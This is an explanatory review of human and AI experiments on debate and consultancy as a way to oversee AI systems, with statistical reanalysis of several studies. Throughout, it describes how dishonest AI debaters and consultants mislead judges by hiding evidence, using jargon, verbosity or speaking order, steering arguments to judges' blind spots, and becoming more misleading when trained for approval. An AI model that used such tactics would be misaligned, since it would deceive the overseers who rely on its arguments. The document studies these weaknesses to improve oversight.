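Khan and colleagues' most surprising finding was that judges became more accurate when debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate when consultants did.

To measure persuasiveness, the team held a tournament between 20 AI debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches. The team rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Each debater received one rating for arguing for correct answers, $E_C$, and another for arguing for incorrect ones, $E_I$. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, these ratings imply that the judge will be right with probability

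$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_C - E_I)/400}}.$$

If a debater's ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers are equal, the judge is right half the time. If the rating for correct answers is 200 points higher, the judge is right 76% of the time. Accuracy therefore depends on the difference between the ratings, not on how high they are. In the tournament, the difference tended to be larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The team then had copies of each model debate each other on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

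Part of the opposite result for consultants is arithmetic. If the judge accepts a consultant's right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, the consultant's win rate is $w = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)$. The judge's accuracy, $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$, is then

$$a + \tfrac{1}{2} - w \;\le\; \tfrac{3}{2} - w.$$

If a consultant argues for the right answer in half its sessions and wins 80% overall, the judge can be at most 70% accurate. Even if the consultant wins every session in which its answer is right, it must also win 60% of those in which its answer is wrong. Debate doesn't have this limit, because when two copies of a model argue, one copy's win is the other's loss, so the average win rate stays at 50% however persuasive the model becomes.

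The arithmetic explains why persuasive consultants do harm. It doesn't explain why persuasive debaters help, but the judges' mistakes suggest a reason. Khan and colleagues read every session in which a human judge had chosen wrongly. In 74% of the consultancies among these, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it, and a more skilled consultant hides it better.

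In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and has an incentive to quote the missing passage. The most common problem in the wrongly judged debates (67%) was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. More skilled debaters should make this mistake less often, and they can still quote the passage however skilled their opponent is at lying. Michael and colleagues found similar patterns with human debaters and consultants.

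The evidence that persuasiveness helps *human* judges is weaker. Khan and colleagues collected 519 judgments of sessions with two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. People judged these debates less accurately than any batch of GPT-4 debates. But accuracy in the first GPT-4 batch, which used an ordinary version of the model without best-of-16, was already in the same range as in the final test. The human results therefore show that weak models make poor debaters, but not that selecting a strong model's most persuasive arguments helps. A small gain could have gone unnoticed because the batches used different questions.

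All of these models had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate might not work with deceptive models. Choosing the best of 16 arguments is also a much weaker form of optimization than training a model to win, and that training could teach the model ways of misleading judges that it would not otherwise find.

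### Is a hidden text a fair imitation of superhuman ability?

Hiding a text from the judge imitates a gap in knowledge, not in reasoning, so success with it may not carry over to arguments that a judge cannot follow even with all the material at hand. Khan and colleagues settled on hidden texts after debate had failed to help in other settings they tried. When GPT-4 both debated and judged questions from ten standard tests, with no difference in ability or information, debate did worse than asking one model directly on nine of the ten. They also had GPT-4 debate in front of a weaker judge, Claude 2, and the debates didn't improve the judge's answers.

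The researchers hid the story from the judge for practical reasons. A judge with the same material as the debaters can ignore the debate and answer alone, whereas a judge without the story has to rely on the debaters. Hiding the text also let the team use its strongest model as the judge, which helped because weaker models were easily misled by trivial points. Finally, debater models at the time often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer to a factual or mathematical question, but a long story contains quotations that can support either side. The researchers list the narrow gap as a limitation and recommend retrying the other settings with better models.

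Michael and colleagues argue more generally that many important questions, including hard scientific ones, also depend on far more material than fits in a debate, so picking out the right evidence is a realistic part of the task. But they accept that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or a pattern learned from many examples, may not reduce to a few quotations.

These replies justify starting with hidden texts, but they don't remove the objection. In a dispute about a story, one sentence can show that a debater is wrong, but a long chain of reasoning may contain no such sentence. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments at OpenAI, in which Barnes and Christiano had people debate tricky physics questions. The dishonest debater could build a long, many-step argument, and the honest debater could know it was wrong without being able to say where. Barnes called these obfuscated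 arguments. They caused little trouble in the debates about stories, so stories may avoid one of the hardest problems for debate.

The AI debaters in these experiments are now several generations old, and the judges, unusually, began with almost no opinion. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Later human studies used no hidden text and had people judge claims they already had views on.

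## Judging debates on claims people already have views about

People who oversee AI systems, unlike judges of debates about hidden stories, will often already have a view on the question, such as whether a medicine works. Two human studies, from 2025 and October 2026, tested debate on such claims. In both, judges were right more often after a debate than before it, while consultancy did not improve their accuracy. Both results are less certain than they appear from the averages.

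### How a prior belief enters a verdict

A prior belief can affect a verdict without any bias. According to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{strength of the evidence}.$$

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the answer were right than if it were wrong. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then reads evidence with a strength of three. The odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so the judge still picks the wrong answer despite weighing the evidence perfectly. To persuade this judge, the honest debater needs evidence with a strength above four, whereas a strength above one is enough for a judge who starts at 50%.

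Belief bias, in which people rate an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, adds a second effect. If the judge treats the strength of the same evidence as 1.5 instead of three, the probability rises only to 27%. The prior belief then counts twice, as the starting point and in the judge's reading of the evidence. The verdict is the same in both cases, so researchers also need people's ratings of the arguments to detect the bias.

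Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, measured people's beliefs about eight disputed political claims, then had them rate the quality of arguments like those that circulate on social media. Some arguments gave evidence that strongly supported their conclusion, and others did not. Participants' prior beliefs influenced the ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, similarly found that in online debates, readers' political and religious ideology mattered more to persuasion than the debaters' language.

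People with strong views may still be able to recognise a bad argument. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) found, in one analysis of an earlier experiment, that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The effect appeared only when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, so it may depend on the method. Even so, a judge could mark down every argument for the other side and still tell the good ones from the bad.

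### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 Americans about the pandemic and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judges assessed a balanced set of true and false factual claims, such as that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19, or that talking can produce droplets that stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. Judges said whether they thought a claim was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. A session took about 11 minutes.

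GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and was instructed to put winning ahead of absolute honesty. It could cite web pages the researchers had collected for each side, but the judges had no access to those pages and had to rely on what the AI wrote about them.

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
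| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points, and consultancy lowered it slightly. The difference was larger in the Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of the judges' stated confidence (lower is better). Someone who says "50%" every time scores 0.25, and the judges initially did worse than that. Debate brought their score slightly below 0.25. Consultancy made it much worse, and the judges who reported high confidence after consultancy were often wrong.

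Some of the initial scores may be too harsh because judges gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, while a person guessing between two answers has a 50% chance of being right. A judge who was unsure and reported a confidence of 20 would have been scored as if they believed the other answer was probably right. However, this can't easily explain why the scores moved in opposite directions under the two methods.

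### Why consultancy did not help judges who could discriminate

The consultancy judges could partly distinguish right consultants from wrong ones. When a consultant argued against a judge's initial answer, it persuaded the judge 74.7% of the time if the consultant was right and 50.7% if the consultant was wrong. Despite this 24-point difference, the judges' accuracy fell.

As with the quiz takers, more judges started out right than wrong, with about 61 of every 100 sessions beginning with a right answer and 39 with a wrong one. The consultant argued for the right answer in half of the sessions and for the wrong one in the other half, so it opposed about 31 judges who were right and 19 who were wrong. It misled half of the 31, or 15.6, and corrected three-quarters of the 19, or 14.4. This gives an expected accuracy of 60.2% after consultancy, very close to the 60.0% that Rahman and colleagues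 measured.

More generally, suppose a share $r$ of judges start with the right answer. If reading an argument corrects a share $c$ of the wrong judges and misleads a share $h$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-r)c - rh,$$

which is positive only when

$$r < \frac{c}{c+h}.$$

Given the consultants' two success rates, this break-even point is about 60%. If switching rates had stayed the same, judges who knew a little less would have gained from the same consultants, and judges who knew more would have lost.

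Rahman and colleagues report fewer switches from right answers to wrong ones after debates. Judges started the debates with slightly more right answers that they could have switched away from, but their accuracy still increased.

### Do the tests allow for repeated judgments?

The 448 consultancy sessions came from only 68 people (6.6 each on average), and the 448 debate sessions came from 51 (8.8 each). If some people are generally better judges than others, sessions judged by the same person are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of the result.

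The study includes statistical models that allow for this, with a separate effect for each participant. But these models test only whether mainstream judges and sceptics differed in accuracy, not whether debate beat consultancy overall.

By a rough calculation, debate's ten-point lead in final accuracy is probably still statistically significant after accounting for repeated sessions by the same person. If every session were independent, the lead would be 3.2 times its standard error, and about two is enough for significance. The usual correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of sessions per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's results. The lead is still about 2.5 standard errors if $\rho$ is 0.1, and 2.1 if it is 0.2.

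A bigger problem is that all 68 people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a stronger group and had already practised the task. Their initial accuracy was only two points higher, so they did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Some of the ten-point lead may be due to the judges rather than to debate.

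### Did debate help the sceptics?

Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues suggest that mainstream judges may benefit particularly from hearing competing evidence.

A better explanation of the numbers is that mainstream judges gained more from debate because they had done worse with a single consultant. After debates, both groups were right about 70% of the time. The reported leads imply that after consultancies, mainstream judges were right about 56% of the time and sceptics about 64%. Perhaps the sceptics were warier of a lone adviser who cited authorities, but nobody tested this. The difference in gains could also be due to chance, since the test of whether belief changed the effect of debate gave a p-value of 0.13.

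The sceptics' gain is also uncertain. A difference of 4.7 points between two sets of about 220 sessions is roughly one standard error, even before correcting for repeated judgments. The sceptics were the judges whose prior beliefs most often conflicted with the science, so the study provides only weak evidence that debate helps the people who most need correcting.

Their beliefs about the pandemic may also have had little to do with many of the claims. One claim was about whether flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses, and a person who thinks the virus was man-made may have no opinion on that. GPT-4o had matched claims to the survey questions by similarity of meaning, which doesn't ensure that an answer to one commits a person to an answer to the other.

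The final version of the study also had people judge claims about climate change, and it reports that debate led consultancy by 4–10% across the two subjects. The COVID-19 lead was ten points, so the climate lead was presumably about four. A four-point lead needs around 1,100 sessions for each method to reach statistical significance, so the climate result would add little evidence on its own.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

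Carro and colleagues tied the general belief more closely to the question. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as controlled nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, one fitting each general statement. In the human experiments, 67% of participants' specific answers matched their general belief.

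Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with no sources to cite. In the debate about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, the honest debater said that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976 and that the American ban had cost it lucrative routes. The other debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

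Each person judged a single debate or consultancy, which avoids the problem of repeated judgments. The percentages in the study's appendix translate into these numbers of people:

| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 29 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| Debate, all | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
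| Consultancy, all | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

Most of the improvement came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Because most of them were still wrong, a developer who used only their verdicts for training would reward the dishonest debater more often than the honest one. People with a true general belief ended up at 70%. The debate narrowed the gap between the two groups from 42 points to 26, so the judge's starting belief still affected the verdict more than the debate did.

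### Is 57.6% better than guessing?

With 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with a true value from about 47% to 67%. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% about 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues' statistically significant result was the improvement to 57.6% from 41.3%, which is below chance (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests).

Low initial accuracy makes improvement easier, because even indiscriminate switching then corrects more people than it misleads. If the 23 people who switched had done so indiscriminately, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer, but 19 did. A test against this stricter standard gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the debates do seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

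Two other groups in the study provide evidence beyond the 92 judges. People in these groups went through the same steps and gave their own verdicts after reading a debate, before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Those individual verdicts test the same thing.

| | People | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Later discussed it with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
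| Later discussed it with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Pooling the groups shrinks the gain from 16 points to ten. In one group it was less than four, which shows how much a result from about 100 people can vary. But the larger sample started close to 50% accuracy and ended clearly above chance, with a likely range of 53% to 64%. Debate corrected 35% of the people who began wrong and misled 16% of those who began right. By the formula above, it would help any group that started with less than about 69% accuracy.

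An accuracy of 59% is still low. Five commercial AI models answered the same questions without any debate and were right 85% to 93% of the time. People who could trust such a model would be right far more often if they simply asked it for the answer, but oversight is for cases where nobody knows whether the model can be trusted.

### Debate against consultancy

Carro and colleagues report in their abstract that debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not. They tested these two changes separately, and the human results do not include a direct test of debate against consultancy. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not establish that the groups differ.

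Final accuracy was 57.6% in the debate group and 48.8% in the consultancy group. With samples of this size, a gap of nine points could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3). The groups were also not well matched. In the consultancy group, 48 of the 80 people (60%) had a true general belief, compared with 47 of the 92 (51%) in the debate group. Comparing people with the same general belief widens the gap to 11 points, which is still within the range of chance. Using all 324 debate judges doesn't solve the sample-size problem because the consultancy group still has only 80 people.

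The pattern of switching is more informative than the averages. In consultancy, 34 of 80 people changed their answers, and slightly more of them moved away from the truth than towards it. The consultant, Claude Opus 4.5, disagreed with about half of the 80. If nearly all of the switches were towards its side, it persuaded about 85% of the people it argued against, whether or not it was right. In the COVID-19 consultancies, GPT-4o had persuaded between half and three-quarters. Judges in both experiments could question the consultant, but in Carro and colleagues' study this seems not to have protected them at all.

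Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy stayed flat. After debates, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

Verdicts were somewhat more accurate when judges were confident after a debate. Among the judges in the first two groups of the table, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75%, but only 28% of verdicts met the threshold. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, where judges had verified quotations, 94% of verdicts at 75% confidence or above were right. A developer who kept only confident verdicts would therefore get a much less reliable signal on these science questions than on the stories.

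### Does the correction carry over to related questions?

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% (likely range 49% to 67%) on the related question after it.

Carro and colleagues interpret the similarity between this result and the 57.6% on the debated question as a sign that the benefit transfers. The two figures are less than one point apart, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, so the benefit could transfer completely or not at all. Since neither figure is clearly above chance on its own, their similarity is weak evidence that people learned something general.

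In all ten topics, the true general statement is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress, and the false one is that they have not. This could also produce an apparent gain in accuracy, because reading several hundred detailed words about a technology might make its existence seem more plausible, regardless of who argued better. The consultancy result suggests that this effect is not strong, since people there read about the same technologies and did not become more accurate. But a fair test would include achievements that many people wrongly believe have happened.

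A few of the "true" statements are also open to dispute. One, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, depends on what counts as an organ. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from specialist sources, and no outside experts checked them.

### What might explain the different results

The COVID-19 judges finished at 70% and the science judges at 59%, but the COVID-19 judges had also started about 15 points higher. They gained seven points in debates with web sources, while the science judges gained ten in debates without any, so the higher final score is not evidence that the sources helped.

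Sources could help or harm the judges. Rahman and colleagues found plenty of accurate pages for the true side but had to search unreliable sites to support the false side, so the honest debater probably had better material. However, the judges saw only GPT-4o's account of each page, and GPT-4o had expanded the search snippets into fuller text. A citation the judge can't open is closer to a claim of authority than to the verified quotations in the debates about stories.

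Rahman and colleagues let judges respond between rounds, whereas Carro and colleagues' debate judges read a finished transcript. Carro and colleagues' consultancy judges, however, held a live conversation, so comparing debate with consultancy mixes the effect of a second debater with the effect of the judge taking part. Interaction is unlikely to explain why debate did better, since Khan and colleagues' judges did equally well with and without questions, but Carro and colleagues' design can't rule it out.

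Repetition may matter more, because a person who judges seven consultancies on COVID-19 has several chances to notice that the AI will defend anything, as the quiz takers seem to have done with Claude. Carro and colleagues' participants had one session each and no such chance. That fits the consultant's greater success with them, though the consultant was also a much stronger model. Collecting one judgment per person makes the statistics cleaner, but practised judges are more realistic for oversight.

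The two experiments also differed in judges' prior beliefs. Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people had firm and familiar opinions, but many of the claims were only loosely connected with those opinions. Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people's beliefs would be weak, and average initial confidence was below 60. In their study, judges who started out less confident gained about four points more than confident ones, though this difference could be due to chance. Neither experiment tested the hardest case, in which a judge is strongly committed to a false answer to the exact question under debate.

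### Questions without a factual answer

Both teams used only claims with a known answer. Carro and colleagues explain that this is a limitation because people hold their strongest beliefs on politically divisive subjects, where many questions have no objective answer. A shift of opinion on those questions would not show that the verdicts were a better signal for training an AI. The researchers think these questions need other measures, such as bias and fairness, and plan to study them separately.

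Whether a government was right to close schools during the pandemic depends partly on facts, such as how far closures slowed infections and how much children's learning suffered. The two studies offer some reason to hope that debate would help a judge with these factual questions. The answer also depends on how the judge weighs one harm against another. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making an error that a debater could expose.

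In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream and sceptical judges ended up about equally accurate, which was good news. On a question of values, though, similar verdicts from people with different starting views could mean that the debate clarified what was at stake, or that the same persuasive debater swayed both groups. The data from these two experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and accuracy, discrimination and the Brier score are undefined when there is no correct answer.

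## How wording, speaking order and bias affect verdicts

Factors that have no bearing on the answer, such as an argument's length or which side judges hear first, can also sway verdicts. If they do, training will reward debaters for exploiting these factors as well as for being right. An October 2026 experiment measured their influence using debates in which the researchers knew the right answer.

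### Debates about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used AI-written debates about four short detective stories. In each debate, the true side accused the culprit, and the false side accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty. Judges did not see the story. They read six speeches, in which each side gave its account of the facts, made its argument and rebutted the other side. Debaters could interpret the facts differently but were not allowed to invent any.

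In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The main clue against the culprit, Fiona Duncan, is the marks her pointed heels left in the carpet. The side arguing for the false answer accused a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets.

The researchers analysed verdicts from 369 people recruited online, each of whom judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. They had excluded people who read faster than 400 words per minute or failed a question about the story, so the remaining judges had probably read the arguments. An unaltered debate was read by 72 judges, and the other 297 read one in which one side's wording appealed to a known bias.

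The researchers altered the true side's wording in half of these debates and the false side's in the other half. If they had altered only the false side's, a drop in accuracy could have meant either that the wording attracted judges to that side or that it made the debate harder to follow and left more of them guessing. Testing the wording on each side separates these explanations. Wording that attracts judges should make them more accurate when the true side uses it and less accurate when the false side does, while wording that only confuses them should not help either side.

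### How far did the wording move verdicts?

Liu and colleagues estimated the effect with a logistic model, which predicts the log-odds of a choice:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first speaker wins})}{P(\text{second speaker wins})} = \alpha + \beta X.$$

Here $X$ is 1 if the first speaker has the altered wording, −1 if the second speaker has it, and 0 if neither does. The number $\alpha$ is how much judges favour the first speaker when neither speaker's wording is altered, and $\beta$ is the advantage that altered wording gives the speaker using it.

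The estimates were $\alpha = 0.448$ and $\beta = 0.366$, which correspond to the first speaker winning 69.3% of the time with the altered wording and 52.0% of the time when the opponent has it. The researchers report half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points, as the shift towards the altered side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

About five people read each altered debate, and the test treats their verdicts as independent. By a rough calculation, the shift would still be more than two standard errors from zero even if verdicts on the same debate were correlated at 0.2.

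The four biases had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant alone.

| Bias | What the judge does | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Takes length as a sign of quality | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Gives too much weight to early information | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Takes technical language as a sign of expertise | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
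| Fallacy oversight | Fails to notice faulty reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Only 72 to 76 people judged debates for each bias, which is too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The data are also consistent with all four effects being equal (p = 0.96), so the order in the table means little. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have come from content rather than length.

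The 8.6-point shift comes from comparing altered debates with each other. In the unaltered debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker, compared with 67% when the first speaker had the altered wording and 50% when the second speaker had it. Altered wording therefore appeared to help only the second speaker. This could be chance, since only 72 people were in the unaltered debates, but it makes the shift a less certain estimate of what a debater would gain by changing its wording.

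### The effect on accuracy

Judges were right about 51% of the time in both the altered and the unaltered debates. The altered wording was on the true side as often as on the false side, so average accuracy did not fall. If the two groups were equal in size, the reported figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the true side had the altered wording and about 43% when the false side did. The wording seems to have helped true and false accusations about equally.

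A debater defending the wrong answer could therefore win about 57% of the time against an opponent who argued plainly. If both sides used the same kind of wording, the effects might cancel out, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Even without altered wording, judges of the detective-story debates did no better than guessing. They did much better in the debates about science-fiction stories, where they had verified quotations to rely on. The detective stories were also puzzles, and the false side accused a suspect whom many people had wrongly blamed after reading the whole story. No group of judges answered without a debate, so the plain debates may have helped people who would otherwise have done worse than chance.

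### Who resisted the altered wording?

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had seemed biased in its style or reasoning. Of the 297 who had read an altered debate, 88 (30%) correctly named the altered side. These people had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = 0.014).

Noticing the wording may have helped people resist it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid alerting judges to it. People who had just rejected a side may have been more inclined to call it biased. Participants were also poor at detecting bias in general, reporting it in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the unaltered ones.

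People who named the altered side were no more accurate than the others (52% compared with 51%). This makes sense because the altered wording was equally likely to be on either side.

Confidence and experience didn't protect judges either. Judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time, so keeping only the confident verdicts would not have helped. People who knew more about the bias were just as likely to follow the altered side. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and court decisions, cites experiments that found anchoring and framing effects (different responses to the same facts described differently) in professional judges, so their training evidently does not remove these biases.

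### Does physical evidence help?

The researchers could classify the explanations that 242 participants gave for their verdicts. The 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to such evidence might help them.

The link between citing physical evidence and being right is only a correlation, and most of it comes from one story. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with four of the 16 who didn't. The decisive clue in that story was physical, so people who cited physical evidence had often found the answer already. In a story about a missing quarterback, those who cited physical evidence were right less often than the others (63% compared with 76%). Only three people cited physical evidence in the other two stories, which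 were also the hardest.

Attention to physical evidence did not seem to protect people from the effect of wording, since those who cited it chose the altered side 69% of the time. One participant, who read a version of the necklace debate in which the case against the colonel was verbose, found that case "more persuasive" because his large pockets offered a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet.

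The most promising group was the nine people who pointed to a contradiction in the case. All nine reached the right verdict, but they had all judged the quarterback story, which most people judged correctly anyway.

### Debates chosen because they swayed AI judges

Liu and colleagues tested the altered debates on six AI models before showing them to people. They kept a debate only if the altered wording moved at least one model's verdict towards the altered side and moved none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect of similar changes in unselected debates.

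The altered wording affected the models' verdicts more than people's. Across all the altered debates, the models were right 78% of the time when the true side had the altered wording and 28% when the false side did. For people, the figures were roughly 60% and 43%. The researchers chose the debates for their effect on these same models, which exaggerates the effect on the models. Still, the comparison suggests that wording that sways an AI judge may sway a person much less.

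This selection is more realistic as a model of training, which also keeps whatever wins. A debater trained on human verdicts could try many more variations and learn from the judges it needed to persuade, so its effect might be larger than 8.6 points. But Liu and colleagues trained no debaters, so their experiment can't show whether training would produce this kind of wording. Wen and colleagues' models became more misleading when trained for approval, although they had no opponent.

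The study used only four stories, which also limits how far the result applies to other subjects. This doesn't undermine the comparison within those stories. Each side had the altered wording equally often in every story, so a story with an especially convincing false suspect affected both groups alike.

### Does the first speaker have an advantage?

Speaking order appeared to affect verdicts more than wording did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

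However, the researchers used only one speaking order for each story, so the comparison is really between two pairs of stories.

| Story | True side spoke | Accuracy | First speaker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 66% |
| Leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% | 49% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 71% |

The accuracy figures come from participants who explained their verdicts, and the last column is calculated from those figures. The true side may have won more often in the first two stories because it spoke first, or because those stories were easier. Even if order had no effect and the researchers had assigned it at random, there would be a one-in-six chance that the true side spoke first in the two easiest stories. The very small p-value was calculated by treating each judge as a separate test of speaking order,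 but there were only four stories.

The first speaker won clearly in three of the four stories. An order effect could explain this pattern, but so could a convincing case against the innocent suspect in the briefcase story. To tell the difference, researchers would need to show each story to some judges in one order and to others in the reverse.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four AI models debated one another before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, and also had the last word. Liu and colleagues' human judges did not favour the second speaker, even though that speaker also had the last word.

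Late arguments can also mislead people. Michael and colleagues found some wrong verdicts in which the judge changed sides and ended the debate before hearing a reply to the argument that had persuaded them. The researchers suggest requiring another round after a judge changes sides like this.

Many debate experiments try to prevent order effects by having both debaters write each turn at the same time and showing their arguments in both orders. Carro and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of human judges. A judge may still favour the first speaker, but across many debates this preference no longer helps one answer more than the other.

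### Random errors and systematic errors

Swapping the order turns a systematic error into a random one, which tends to cancel out over many verdicts.

Suppose a debate's outcome can depend on any one of ten factual questions, and a judge has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are random, asking the judge three times and taking the majority answer raises accuracy from 90% to 97%. Now suppose the judge always answers nine of the questions correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. Average accuracy is still 90%, but asking again doesn't help. A dishonest debater who knows the judge gets the tenth question wrong can try to make every debate depend on it, and will win whenever that succeeds.

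In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that this makes debate vulnerable because debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, a later paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata found that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. This is the judge hacking that Kenton and colleagues saw in mathematics debates, aimed at human weaknesses.

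If a dishonest debater wins 57% of its debates by using jargon, collecting more verdicts will make training reward jargon more reliably. A judge who errs at random but is right 60% of the time would still reward the honest debater more often.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Developers can correct errors they know about, but they will not know about every weakness in their judges. For example, in one set of instructions for their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the AI judge to ignore persuasive language and reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it. They also warned the judge that the model might cite results that did not exist.

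UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate protocol for when nobody knows which questions people answer wrongly. It assumes that people answer at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob that it is false. Bob may overrule the judge's answers to some questions, as long as his rule for choosing them would cover at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can then win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

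It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. Suppose they are wrong about 500 of 10,000 ordinary questions, or 5%. A debate might depend on only 20 questions, and trained debaters could steer it so that all 20 were among those 500. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then not predict the judge's accuracy in the debate.

The protocol could also be too strict. A commenter on the post pointed out that the questions relevant to a particular dispute may be a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every answer Alice needs. The commenter also asked how to measure $\varepsilon$ when the right answers are unknown. One reply was that a team of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare with the judge's. Another was to increase $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stopped being useful, then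 reduce it slightly.

### Can an opponent expose the trick?

In a debate, an opponent can answer such tricks, for example by restating a jargon-filled argument in plain English. In Liu and colleagues' study, the opponent's speeches stayed the same whether or not the other side's wording had changed, so the opponent never responded to the altered wording. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of unanswered tricks, and they do not quite support the paper's conclusion that presentation can influence judges even when the other side has a chance to respond.

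Judges who named the altered side were less likely to choose it, so pointing out a trick might weaken its effect. But they were not more accurate, and many people saw bias in debates that had not been altered. A dishonest debater could exploit this by accusing an honest opponent of hiding behind jargon when the subject needed technical terms. To help the judge find the truth, an honest debater would have to show what was wrong with the other side's argument as well as how its wording misled.

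Experiments with artificial judges partly support this defence. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* tested a judge that could not learn from its mistakes. As the agents became more capable, the judge's accuracy fell when it heard from one adviser but stayed flat when two debated. But debate was barely better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random parts of the image. The opponent seems mostly to have limited exploitation of the judge, without helping it settle harder questions. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that in mathematics an opponent reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

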